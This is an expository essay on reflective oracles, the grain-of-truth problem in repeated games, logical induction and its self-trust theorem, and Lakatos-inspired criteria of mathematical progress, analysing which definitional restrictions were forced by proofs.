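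An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. If u₁ is 0.8 and u₀ is 0.5, the probability is 0.65 and the agent takes action 1. The agent can randomise only when the two actions have equal expected utility.

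Several such agents can play one another, each treating the others as an ordinary part of its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the oracle's answers to their queries are correct if and only if the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, so in Matching Pennies both players must show heads half the time. Some games have more than one equilibrium, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If two drivers must choose a side of the road, for example, both choose the left under one oracle and the right under another.

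### Why a reflective oracle exists

The self-opposing machine shows how the existence proof works. The correct answer to its query is 1 when x is below ½ and 0 when x is above ½. Plotted against x, the correct answer drops from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, where the oracle's behaviour and the correct answer agree. Allowing every answer at ½ fills the gap with a vertical line, which meets the diagonal at x = ½.

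Fallenstein and colleagues do this for all machines at once. They consider a pair of infinite tables, one listing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the other listing the probability that each machine outputs 1. A rule assigns each pair a set of acceptable revisions. In a revision, the oracle's answers must be correct according to the old table of machines, and each machine's entry must follow from the old entries for whatever the machine becomes after one step of computation. If a pair is among its own acceptable revisions, its oracle answers are correct about machines that use those same answers.

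Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, just as it guaranteed the existence of probabilities that are almost accurate about their own values. As before, the set of acceptable revisions must be convex (closed under mixing), and acceptability must be preserved in the limit.

Suppose the oracle always had to answer 0 at equality. Take a sequence of tables in which M outputs 1 with probability p + 1/n. The correct answer is 1 for every n. In the limit, M's probability is exactly p and the answer is still 1, which the new rule forbids, so the second condition fails. Allowing both 0 and 1 at equality, but nothing in between, fixes this, but then the set of acceptable answers isn't convex. The proof needs the oracle to be free to give either answer or randomize between them.

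### From the oracle to a grain of truth

A machine may also run forever without an output. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never stops. Under a stricter definition, the oracle answers as though the probability of 1 were some number q between 0.5 and 0.8. A program can find q by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, and ten queries narrow q to a range about a thousandth wide.

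Reflective oracles solve a problem with beliefs about computable strategies. No program can list exactly the programs that always produce a move, so a reasoner can't compute a mixture over them by listing them and weighting each one. With a reflective oracle, the reasoner can use the full list of programs, because the oracle makes each one a complete strategy by assigning to moves any probability the program leaves unassigned.

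Leike and colleagues use this to build their class, which consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. The class includes all computable strategies. It also includes a suitable mixture over its own members and a best response to that mixture, because an agent can use the oracle to compare its actions. The class therefore contains best responses to beliefs over itself, as the grain of truth problem requires. Economists had posed the problem long before, which is relevant to whether its solution counts as novel.

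A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players reach an equilibrium when they also have to learn which game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who don't know they are playing Matching Pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. Each is nearly certain that departing from its routine would lead to zero reward forever, so neither ever tries anything else. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. This isn't an equilibrium, since the second player would do better by always showing tails. Both players have a grain of truth, but their priors deter them from the experiments that would correct their beliefs.

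*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues show that if all players do this over the reflective class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. They therefore converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't know at first that other players exist. The players may still respond badly in situations that never arise, since they can't learn about them.

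Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, report that it did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In any computable repeated game whose rules the players know, if Bayesian players have suitable priors over the reflective class, their play almost surely comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to experiment deliberately or know that their opponents are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracle to more than two outputs and apply it to an agent that predicts its own later actions.

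### How the class avoids the impossibility results

The reflective class meets most of Nachbar's conditions. Its members can learn to predict one another, it contains best responses, and any computable change to a strategy in the class gives another strategy in the class. But it does not contain a deterministic version of every randomising strategy. To show this, Wyeth and colleagues number all the machines and define a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what machine t would do and does the opposite. No deterministic strategy in the class is a version of this one, because each is some machine t and at step t makes a move that this one never makes at that step.

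This also weakens Nachbar's case for the condition. Nachbar argued that a randomising strategy is more complicated than its deterministic version, because one can always remove the randomness by ranking the actions and taking the highest-ranked one with positive probability. With a reflective oracle, removing the randomness may be harder than randomising, because an agent would have to recognise exact ties, which the oracle does not reveal. Leike and colleagues note that optimal deterministic strategies always exist but usually lie outside the class.

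The answer to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their own games have computable payoffs, and that numbers drawn from a continuous range are almost never computable. This restriction excludes nearly all the payoffs that Foster and Young considered. Wyeth and colleagues also note that the oracle's choices about machines that never halt affect the players' beliefs and can make two actions exactly equal in value, which explains how ties can occur even when payoffs are computable.

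The exclusion probably matters little in practice. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, a player who rounds each one to the nearest hundredth and then plays optimally loses at most 0.01 per round on average. The rounded game is computable, and an approximate equilibrium of it is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with a slightly larger margin. However, such a player is no longer perfectly rational about its true payoffs, and Foster and Young assumed perfect rationality.

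### What is limit-computable

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of the oracle's answer probabilities that converge to the right values. Their program works through an endless list of queries. At stage k, it assigns rounded answers to the first k queries, runs the machines they refer to for k steps and checks for contradictions. If it finds a contradiction that it can't repair by adding further answers, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so the answers eventually settle.

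With this oracle, every strategy in the class has limit-computable probabilities, and so do the Thompson samplers that converge to approximate equilibrium in every computable game. Some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could calculate the oracle's answers closely enough, a machine could use it to calculate the answer about itself without querying the oracle, then do the opposite with certainty, which would make the oracle wrong. So no program can calculate in advance how long an approximation of the oracle must run to reach a given accuracy, since running it that long would compute the oracle. Leike and colleagues are right that programs can approximate their agents arbitrarily closely, but an agent that has to move at a fixed time can't determine whether its approximation is good enough.

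### Exception-barring or lemma-incorporation

The solution can look like Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra, with the researchers keeping to a safe region and leaving out the difficult cases. Rational players in general can't learn to predict one another, so the theorem covers only players who consult one particular oracle, in games with computable payoffs.

The computable strategies would have been the obvious safe region, but the best response to a computable strategy is not always computable. The reflective class is larger. It still excludes some conceivable strategies, but it is much broader than the classes covered by earlier solutions for games like the prisoner's dilemma.

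The definition of the oracle is the best evidence for lemma-incorporation. The fixed-point theorem requires that the oracle be free to give either answer when the probability equals p, and the self-opposing machine shows that no oracle can exist without this freedom. The freedom doesn't make the oracle's answers less truthful, because Fallenstein and colleagues read 1 as "at least p" and 0 as "at most p", and both are true at equality. The definition therefore also differs from monster-adjustment, which would reinterpret a wrong answer as a right one.

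Researchers also changed the definition later to suit their proofs. In 2016 Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise more freely about machines that might not halt, which made limit-computability slightly easier to prove. Wyeth and colleagues went back to the stricter 2015 version because the looser one is hard to extend to more than two outputs. A reflective oracle is therefore a good example of a proof-generated concept. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) obtains a grain of truth from a different oracle, so other concepts could serve the same purpose.

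The requirement that everyone use the same oracle is harder to classify. The proof needs it because each player's beliefs must cover the others' strategies, which depend on the oracle's answers. But Nachbar had warned that players who both predict and optimise must already be largely coordinated on an equilibrium before play begins. A shared oracle arguably provides that coordination, as it does for the two drivers. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify. They find it most sensible for an agent predicting itself, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture.

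Still, a shared oracle assumes less than an equilibrium does. One oracle works for every computable game, and nobody has to choose the class to suit the payoffs. Computable opponents belong to the class whichever oracle a player uses. The players also begin without knowing one another's strategies, so they have something to learn. The randomisation rule is therefore clearly lemma-incorporation. The shared oracle is too, in form, although the theorem doesn't show how separate agents could come to share one. Only the exclusion of uncomputable payoffs looks much like exception-barring, and rounding recovers most of what that exclusion loses.

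### Feasible agents and incomplete models

A critic could still object that limit-computable agents are far from feasible. Real agents have to act within seconds or days, and the convergence theorems don't establish what they should do with limited computing power. An agent that approximates the oracle badly might also lose the properties the theorems depend on, since its opponents could predict its errors.

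Vanessa Kosoy's alternative is to use *incomplete models*, which specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. A Bayesian hypothesis normally gives a probability for everything the agent will observe, which is why an agent needs a hypothesis as complicated as its opponent. An incomplete model might specify only that an opponent repeats its previous move in every even-numbered round, without predicting the odd-numbered ones. Formally, an incomplete model is the convex set of all probability distributions that fit its description. In 2017 Kosoy proved that, for a suitable countable family of such models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true model in the family.

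This removes much of the need for a grain of truth, because an agent can learn something useful about an opponent it could never fully describe. It doesn't by itself make the agent feasible, since a convergence theorem doesn't limit computing time. It also doesn't show that several such agents would reach an equilibrium.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a partial reply. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. If an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits based on the predictor's forecasts, the ordinary version can fail to learn even the rule that each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Kusum shows that a version with a reflective oracle learns this rule and, more generally, any computable rule that keeps the probability of the next bit between a lower and an upper limit.

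The proof uses the fact that the reflective class contains hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts. Kusum constructs a rival hypothesis that copies the predictor whenever its forecast respects the limits, and otherwise moves the forecast to the nearest permitted value. This rival belongs to the class, so the predictor can't do much worse than it over time. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast and the permitted range at step t. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two limits and C is a constant, then

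expected value of (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2 / 2.

A rule that takes 100 more bits to describe therefore adds at most about 35 to the bound. Because the total is finite, the forecasts almost surely approach the permitted range.

Kusum's theorem narrows the gap with Kosoy on incomplete models, although Kosoy's result covers more kinds of model. Kusum's theorem does not answer the feasibility objection, because it bounds the predictor's errors but not the time it needs to make a forecast, and each forecast still depends on an oracle that no program can compute.

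## Logical induction as a concept shaped by its proof

Unlike an agent with a reflective oracle, a real reasoner has to wait for long calculations to finish, and may have to act on a guess about the result in the meantime. Logical induction is a theory of how to make such guesses well. Part of its definition looks arbitrary until one sees the proof that a logical inductor exists.

### Doubt about theorems

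Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give φ a probability of 10%, but ordinary probability theory forbids this. If φ is true, it follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, similar reasoning requires a probability of 0.

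*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. It uses the term "logical uncertainty" for doubt that thinking alone can settle, such as doubt about the digit, and distinguishes this from doubt about facts such as how a coin landed. Earlier writers had proposed applying the rule about consequences only after the reasoner has proved that one statement follows from another. That removes the demand for certainty but doesn't specify which probability to assign before then.

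A computer has to relax the rules in some way. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute probabilities that equal 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic and add up correctly for claims that Peano arithmetic proves incompatible. Such probabilities are at best limit-computable.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

Philosophers often defend the laws of probability with an argument about betting. A reasoner who breaks the laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit of π can also take money from anyone who gives φ a probability of 10%. Taken strictly, the argument therefore demands knowledge of every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but restrict the bookmakers. Their definition has four parts:

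- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n, and also the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of growing finite lists of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
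- A *trader* supplies a trading strategy for each day. The strategy fixes how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
- A world is *plausible* on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in Dₙ true.

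Write Tᵢ(φ) for the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, counting sales as negative, and W(φ) for 1 or 0 according to whether φ is true in world W. The trader's net worth on day n in that world is the sum, over all sentences φ and all days i up to n, of

Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, considered across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

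Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest loss in any plausible world is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but decides neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

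### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three components.

The market maker sets prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing. For a single sentence, it looks for a price p that stays the same after adding the number of shares the trader would buy at p and rounding any result below 0 up to 0 and any result above 1 down to 1. For example, if the trader buys 0.7 − p shares, the price is 0.7, where it buys nothing. If the trader always buys, the price is 1, and nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that is worth at most $1. Likewise, if the trader always sells, the price is 0.

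A day's strategy involves only finitely many sentences, so the possible prices form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved, so suitable prices exist. The market maker finds fractions close enough to them by searching through all candidates. The trader can then gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world, and so at most $1 over all days.

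The second component gives a trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its trades whenever they could bring its total losses above b dollars in a plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so a large enough budget never restricts it.

The third component combines all efficiently computable traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. The combined trader includes a copy of trader k for each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies that copy's trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The copies' losses can never add up to more than

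Σ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × b = 2 dollars.

Suppose trader 3 exploits the market with a budget of $5. The combined trader receives 1/256 of its gains, so when trader 3 has made $25,600, the combined trader has made $100 from it and lost at most $2 on everything else. If any trader had unlimited gains, the combined trader would too. But the market maker sets prices every day to keep the combined trader's total gains below $1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

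Theorems affect the market maker's prices only through the traders' budgets. A new theorem rules out some worlds, so traders that bet correctly can afford to bet more and those that bet wrongly run short of money.

### Why the traders have limits

The restrictions on traders could be monster-barring, a way to exclude certain traders from the definition just because they would have caused trouble. Whether this is so depends on what goes wrong without the restrictions.

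Continuity is the clearest case, since Brouwer's theorem covers only continuous maps. If traders could respond abruptly to prices, the existence theorem would be false as well as unproved. Gödel's method of self-reference gives, for each day n, a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price that day is below ½. An abrupt trader buys one share of χₙ if the price is below ½ and otherwise sells one.

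1. If the price is below ½, χₙ is true, and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for a share worth $1.
2. If the price is ½ or more, χₙ is false, and the trader has received at least 50 cents for a share worth nothing.

The trader gains at least 50 cents either way. If it waits for each bet to settle before making the next, it never risks more than 50 cents of its own money and its gains have no limit, so it exploits every market. This is a global counterexample to the theorem with the continuity condition dropped, and also a local one, because it breaks the fixed-point step of the proof.

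A continuous trader might buy one share at 0.49, sell one at 0.51 and taper its trades in between. It must make no trade at some price in that range, and the market price can be set there. The sentence χₙ says that its own price on day n is below ½, and in any logical inductor that price converges to ½. If it were below 0.4 on infinitely many days, a trader that bought on those days would keep paying less than 40 cents for shares worth $1. Sellers would profit in the same way if it were above 0.6 that often. Each day's price is still either below ½ or not, so χₙ is either true or false, but the price becomes too close to ½ for traders to profit from the difference.

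The continuity requirement in the definition is proof-generated. Garrabrant and colleagues write that they required continuity "for precisely this purpose", meaning the use of Brouwer's theorem. They also interpret it as traders seeing prices only to finite precision. That assumption about traders is reasonable, but someone trying to describe good reasoning about the digits of π would have had little reason to start with it.

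Reflective oracles randomise so that the self-opposing machine can't contradict them, whereas a logical inductor doesn't randomise and its price only approaches ½. Both definitions made a concession that a fixed-point theorem required, but the oracle's loosens the requirements on answers, while the market's restricts the traders who respond to prices. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a variant closer to the oracle, in which traders never see prices and only sample truth values with the corresponding probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deals with a related circularity by seeking a single fixed point for an oracle and the predictor that depends on it.

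The theorem also needs some limit on the traders' running time. A trader with enough time could calculate the market's price for χₙ on its own and then submit a fixed order to buy or sell. A fixed order is a continuous strategy, so continuity alone would not stop this trader from exploiting the market. The algorithm works because it can run for longer than any of the traders it has to prevent from exploiting it.

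Limited losses are necessary for a simpler reason. If unlimited gains were enough for exploitation, no market could avoid it. One trader could buy a share every day in a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute, while another trader sells one. At each day's price p, the buyer gains 1 − p if the sentence is true, and the seller gains p if it is false. These gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one of the traders has unlimited gains in some plausible world.

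All three restrictions therefore count as lemma-incorporation, though their exact form is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it makes the proofs easier, and they note that a stricter limit would give a cruder reasoner that runs faster. They also call the list of operations that traders may use somewhat arbitrary.

### Expecting theorems before they are proved

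The criterion implies *provability induction*, for example. If a program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1, however long the theorems' proofs are. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that for some ε > 0, the price of φₙ on day n is below 1 − ε for infinitely many n.
2. A trader buys up to one share of φₙ when the price is below 1 − ε, tapering to none at 1 − ε/2. It never holds more than one share in total of sentences that it has not yet seen proved.
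3. It can lose at most $1 on those unsettled shares, so its losses are bounded.
4. The deductive process eventually confirms every φₙ, which frees the trader to buy again. Each share brings a profit of at least ε/2, and the number of shares grows without limit.
5. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

The trader must run in polynomial time even though the proofs may take far longer to appear. It spends a limited number of steps each day checking which of its bets have settled, so it may detect a settlement late. The delay costs it nothing because money in this market earns no interest.

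Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this for all inputs at once. The theory can still prove each case by working through the program's run on that input. By provability induction, for all large enough n, the market gives a probability near 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the run takes far longer than n days.

A related theorem covers the digits of π. If a sequence of digits is so remote that no continuous, polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out places where 7 is more or less common than one in ten, then the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth of these digits being a 7 approaches 10% as n grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular digit on a particular day, because a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23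 were replaced with zeros.

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

The parent in the two-button case could not pass from "my successor has proved that this action works" to "this action works". The *self-trust theorem* gives a probabilistic counterpart. For a sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write down in polynomial time, let f(n) be a later day and pₙ a probability. Let I be a number that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, then rises steadily with that price, and reaches 1 a short distance δₙ above pₙ. Write Eₙ for expected value according to the prices on day n, and 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

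Eₙ(1(φₙ) × I) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(I),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left vanishes as n grows. Roughly, if one asks the reasoner how likely φₙ is, given that it will later consider φₙ more than 95% likely, it answers with at least about 95%. This is so even if it now considers φₙ unlikely.

The theorem needs I to rise gradually. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below ½. A good reasoner should know in advance that φₙ is false if that price is ½ or more. If I rose abruptly, the theorem would require the reasoner to trust the later price even in this case, and the theorem would be false.

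This overcomes an important part of the Löbian obstacle. The reasoner trusts its later beliefs without predicting what they will be. Those beliefs come from the same method and may rest on far more computation. The reasoner can trust them because it never claims that everything it will believe is true.

The answer is incomplete in other ways. The theorem covers one reasoner at different times, but a parent may want to build a successor with a different program. It is also about beliefs, whereas the original agents had to choose actions. Finally, 99.9% trust leaves a small risk at each self-modification, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid by using proofs.

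Logical inductors also learn to trust the theory they reason about, up to a point. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns a probability on day n to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. A reasoner that presumed every theory consistent until refuted would do equally well here, but it would keep trusting inconsistent theories for a long time. Given a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to distrust the nth theory by day n, even when the contradictions take much longer to find.

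### What the criterion gives up

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desiderata from earlier writers and state that logical inductors satisfy twelve, only two of which they deliberately built in. One of the desiderata they give up is *Gaifman inductivity*, which requires that a reasoner's belief in a true universal claim approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more instances of it.

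Logical inductors fail this requirement for the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Peano arithmetic proves, for each number, that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction, so Gaifman inductivity requires the sentence's probability to converge to 1. But a logical inductor's probability for a sentence converges to 1 only if the theory proves the sentence, and to 0 only if the theory refutes it. If the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share once the price was below ½, 25 cents on another once it was below ¼, and so on. The trader would acquire unlimited shares for a total of $1, and in some plausible world each share would be worth $1.

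Changing how the reasoner treats undecidable sentences would not help much, as Mercier and colleagues show for the full version of Gaifman's condition, which covers universal claims of any complexity.

1. Peano arithmetic settles every claim that a finite calculation can check, so the probability of each such claim is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Gaifman's condition makes the probability of "some number has property F" the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property F". If the probability of each instance matches its truth, so does the probability of the whole claim.
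3. Negation extends this to universal claims. Repeating the steps gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability equal to its truth value.
4. A formula of arithmetic can define any limit-computable set of probabilities, so it would also define arithmetical truth. Tarski's theorem rules this out.

In 2013 Sawin and Demski proved a related result. As Garrabrant and colleagues summarise it, no computable process can approximate beliefs that are Gaifman inductive, avoid unfounded certainty and are coherent even in a very weak sense. Marcus Hutter and others published a proposal the same year that keeps Gaifman inductivity and has no computable approximation.

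The loss matters for the procrastination paradox discussed earlier. In the limit, a logical inductor can be certain, for each particular number, that it doesn't code a contradiction, yet still give some probability to the claim that some number does. The agents in the paradox could likewise believe that someone would press the button while each particular day passed without a press. The logical induction criterion doesn't exclude this pattern, but it also doesn't specify an agent, so it doesn't follow that an agent built on a logical inductor would procrastinate.

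Logical inductors also lack another desideratum, efficiency. The market maker's search is far too slow to be practical, and part of the problem is unavoidable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. A program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a price outside some margin after the day calculated for it. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem converges to a limit below 1. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that describes computations, so no logical inductor for such a theory has a computable rate of convergence.

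Garrabrant and colleagues also give up *decision rationality*, the ability to direct effort towards the claims that matter for a decision. Nobody can tell their algorithm to focus on whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They speculate that another algorithm might consult a logical inductor about where to look, but don't develop the idea.

Giving up Gaifman inductivity is a loss of content, and the paper admits it openly. An impossibility proof shows that the desiderata can't all be satisfied together, and the paper lists Gaifman inductivity among the properties it fails to deliver instead of redefining good reasoning to exclude it. The paper also recovers part of the property. Its theorem about contradictions of up to f(n) symbols has a counterpart for any program that never halts, in which the reasoner learns not to expect the program to halt within f(n) steps. The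 impossibility proof doesn't show which desideratum to drop, but a theory of reasoners with limited computing power has good reason to keep computability.

The omission of decision rationality is harder to justify, because no theorem forces it. This is exception-barring, though tolerable in a first paper if researchers later return to the excluded cases. The shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists only the twelve desiderata that logical inductors satisfy, so a reader would not learn from the list that any were excluded. It was abridged for space and refers readers to the full paper.

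### The definitions it replaced

The 2016 paper describes several narrower attempts that preceded the criterion. In 2012, Demski published a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. That is a weak standard for a reasoner with limited time, because the reasoner could give probability 1 to both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" until the program finished, then correct itself and still meet the standard. Such a reasoner is a heuristic counterexample in Lakatos's sense.

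*Inductive coherence*, which Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares proposed in 2016, handled such cases one at a time. It requires the probability of a contradiction to converge to 0. If each sentence in an efficiently computable sequence implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n must converge. In an efficiently computable sequence of triples, if exactly one sentence in each triple must be true, the three probabilities must add up to nearly 1. Logical inductors meet all three conditions, so the newer concept keeps the older one's content. Their probabilities also come to satisfy any other linear relationship between truth values that a program can generate in polynomial time. For example, if exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the seven probabilities come to add up to about 3, even while the reasoner can't tell which three are true.

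Another 2016 paper, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, concerned feedback that arrives late. Sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each block assigned its own remote digit of π. All the sentences in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of ½. But after four blocks, a single digit has decided 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences, so the proportion of true ones keeps swinging and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. The remedy is to judge predictability only on selections of sentences spaced far enough apart that earlier answers arrive before later guesses. *Logical Induction* uses this idea to extend its theorem about unpredictable digits to such blocks.

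This looks like the growth Lakatos described, in which awkward cases lead to better definitions and then to one condition that covers them. But the account comes from the researchers who wrote most of these papers, and it may be as simplified as Lakatos's own distilled history.

### Uses and criticisms up to 2026

Other researchers still use the idea or work on the problem. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* presented logical induction to mathematicians as one answer for programs that have neither proved nor refuted a statement within their budget. Kusum also cites the 2016 paper. The rival hypothesis in Kusum's proof resembles a trader, which can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true.

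Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that a program can find only in the limit, because at any finite stage the program's output doesn't show how close it is to the right value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical induction, but their objection applies to its limiting probabilities.

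It applies less directly to the prices themselves. A program can calculate each day's prices exactly, and provability induction is a theorem about the price of φₙ on day n, well before the deductive process reaches φₙ. Still, the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, and Mercier and colleagues complain about exactly this missing rate of convergence.

One proposal is to look for a computable probability function that learns logical relationships, and to require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Logical inductors satisfy even this modest requirement only in the limit. Conditioning one on A and on "A implies B" produces a logical inductor for the theory with both added as axioms, so its probability for B converges to 1, but that probability may be below 1 on any given day.

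## Criteria of progress for mathematical research programmes after Lakatos

Lakatos's account of counterexamples helps judge the repair of a single theorem, such as the existence theorem for logical inductors. To judge a whole line of research, he relied on novel predictions, but mathematicians rarely make any that an observer could check. Philosophers have since proposed several replacements for this criterion, some based on older remarks by mathematicians.

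### Why extra theorems are not extra content

In *Lakatos's Methodology and its Application to Logic Research Programs*, Molick (2026) points out that Lakatos's demand for new empirical content is hard to apply in logic and mathematics, which have no obvious analogue of such content.

Counting theorems instead of predictions would make progress far too easy, because a theory would only have to prove more than its predecessor. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent proves more than Peano arithmetic does, and a theory that really is inconsistent proves everything. New definitions are also an easy source of theorems. Someone could define a "heptile" as a prime whose digits add up to a multiple of seven, and then publish many theorems about heptiles.

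Confirmation doesn't carry over well to mathematics either. After astronomers had calculated when Halley's comet would return, they still had to wait to see whether it did. In mathematics, a proof both derives a result and establishes that it is correct. If every theorem counted as a confirmed prediction, no programme that kept producing correct proofs could be degenerating.

Any substitute therefore has to limit which theorems count. Teun Koetsier proposes, as Paseau reports in *What the foundationalist filter kept out*, that a research tradition is progressive roughly in proportion to the number of significant theorems and conjectures it generates. Requiring significance excludes the heptiles, but the count is no help until someone has decided which theorems are significant.

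### Von Neumann on distance from experience

John von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, held that mathematical ideas originate in experience but then develop by almost entirely aesthetic standards. A subject far from its empirical source may become art for art's sake, split into many insignificant branches and end as a mass of details. Von Neumann thought that a subject's style was usually classical at first, and that signs of it becoming baroque were a warning. The only remedy he saw was to reintroduce more or less directly empirical ideas.

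Molick, following the philosopher Michael Hallett, treats this as the leading statement of an empiricist criterion, under which the lack of an empirical source may be a sign of degeneration. The original passage is milder, because von Neumann wrote that distance from empirical sources need not be bad if neighbouring subjects have closer links to experience, or if people with exceptionally good taste guide the work. He also gave two examples that count against a strict empiricist criterion. Mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory as abstract subjects, and both became very useful in physics, one after a decade and the other after a century.

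A field's distance from experience is therefore better evidence that it is at risk of failing than that it has failed. The warning still matters somewhat for any field that began with a real phenomenon, because its researchers can ask whether their latest problems still have anything to do with that phenomenon.

### Hilbert's acid test

David Hilbert proposed a different standard in a lecture in Münster in June 1925, published as *On the infinite* (1926). He said the acid test of a new theory is whether it can solve long-known problems that it was not expressly designed to solve. Somebody wanted an old problem solved before the theory existed, and since the theory was not designed to solve it, success is a surprise, much like the comet's return.

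Hilbert's example was Cantor's theory of transfinite numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. According to Molick, Hilbert credited the theory with clarifying old problems in real analysis, the branch of mathematics that underlies calculus. But *Hilbert on the Infinite* (2002) emphasises how much Hilbert did to make set theory respectable, so he may well have chosen a test that he expected it to pass.

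The test is also rather strict. In *Mathematical Problems* (1902), Hilbert had described how John Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the curve along which a falling body gets from one point to a lower one in the least time, so that they could judge their methods by it. The calculus of variations grew out of this and similar problems. The 1925 test gives it no credit for solving them, because mathematicians developed it for that purpose, but solving a hard problem on purpose is surely an achievement.

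### Hallett's criterion clause by clause

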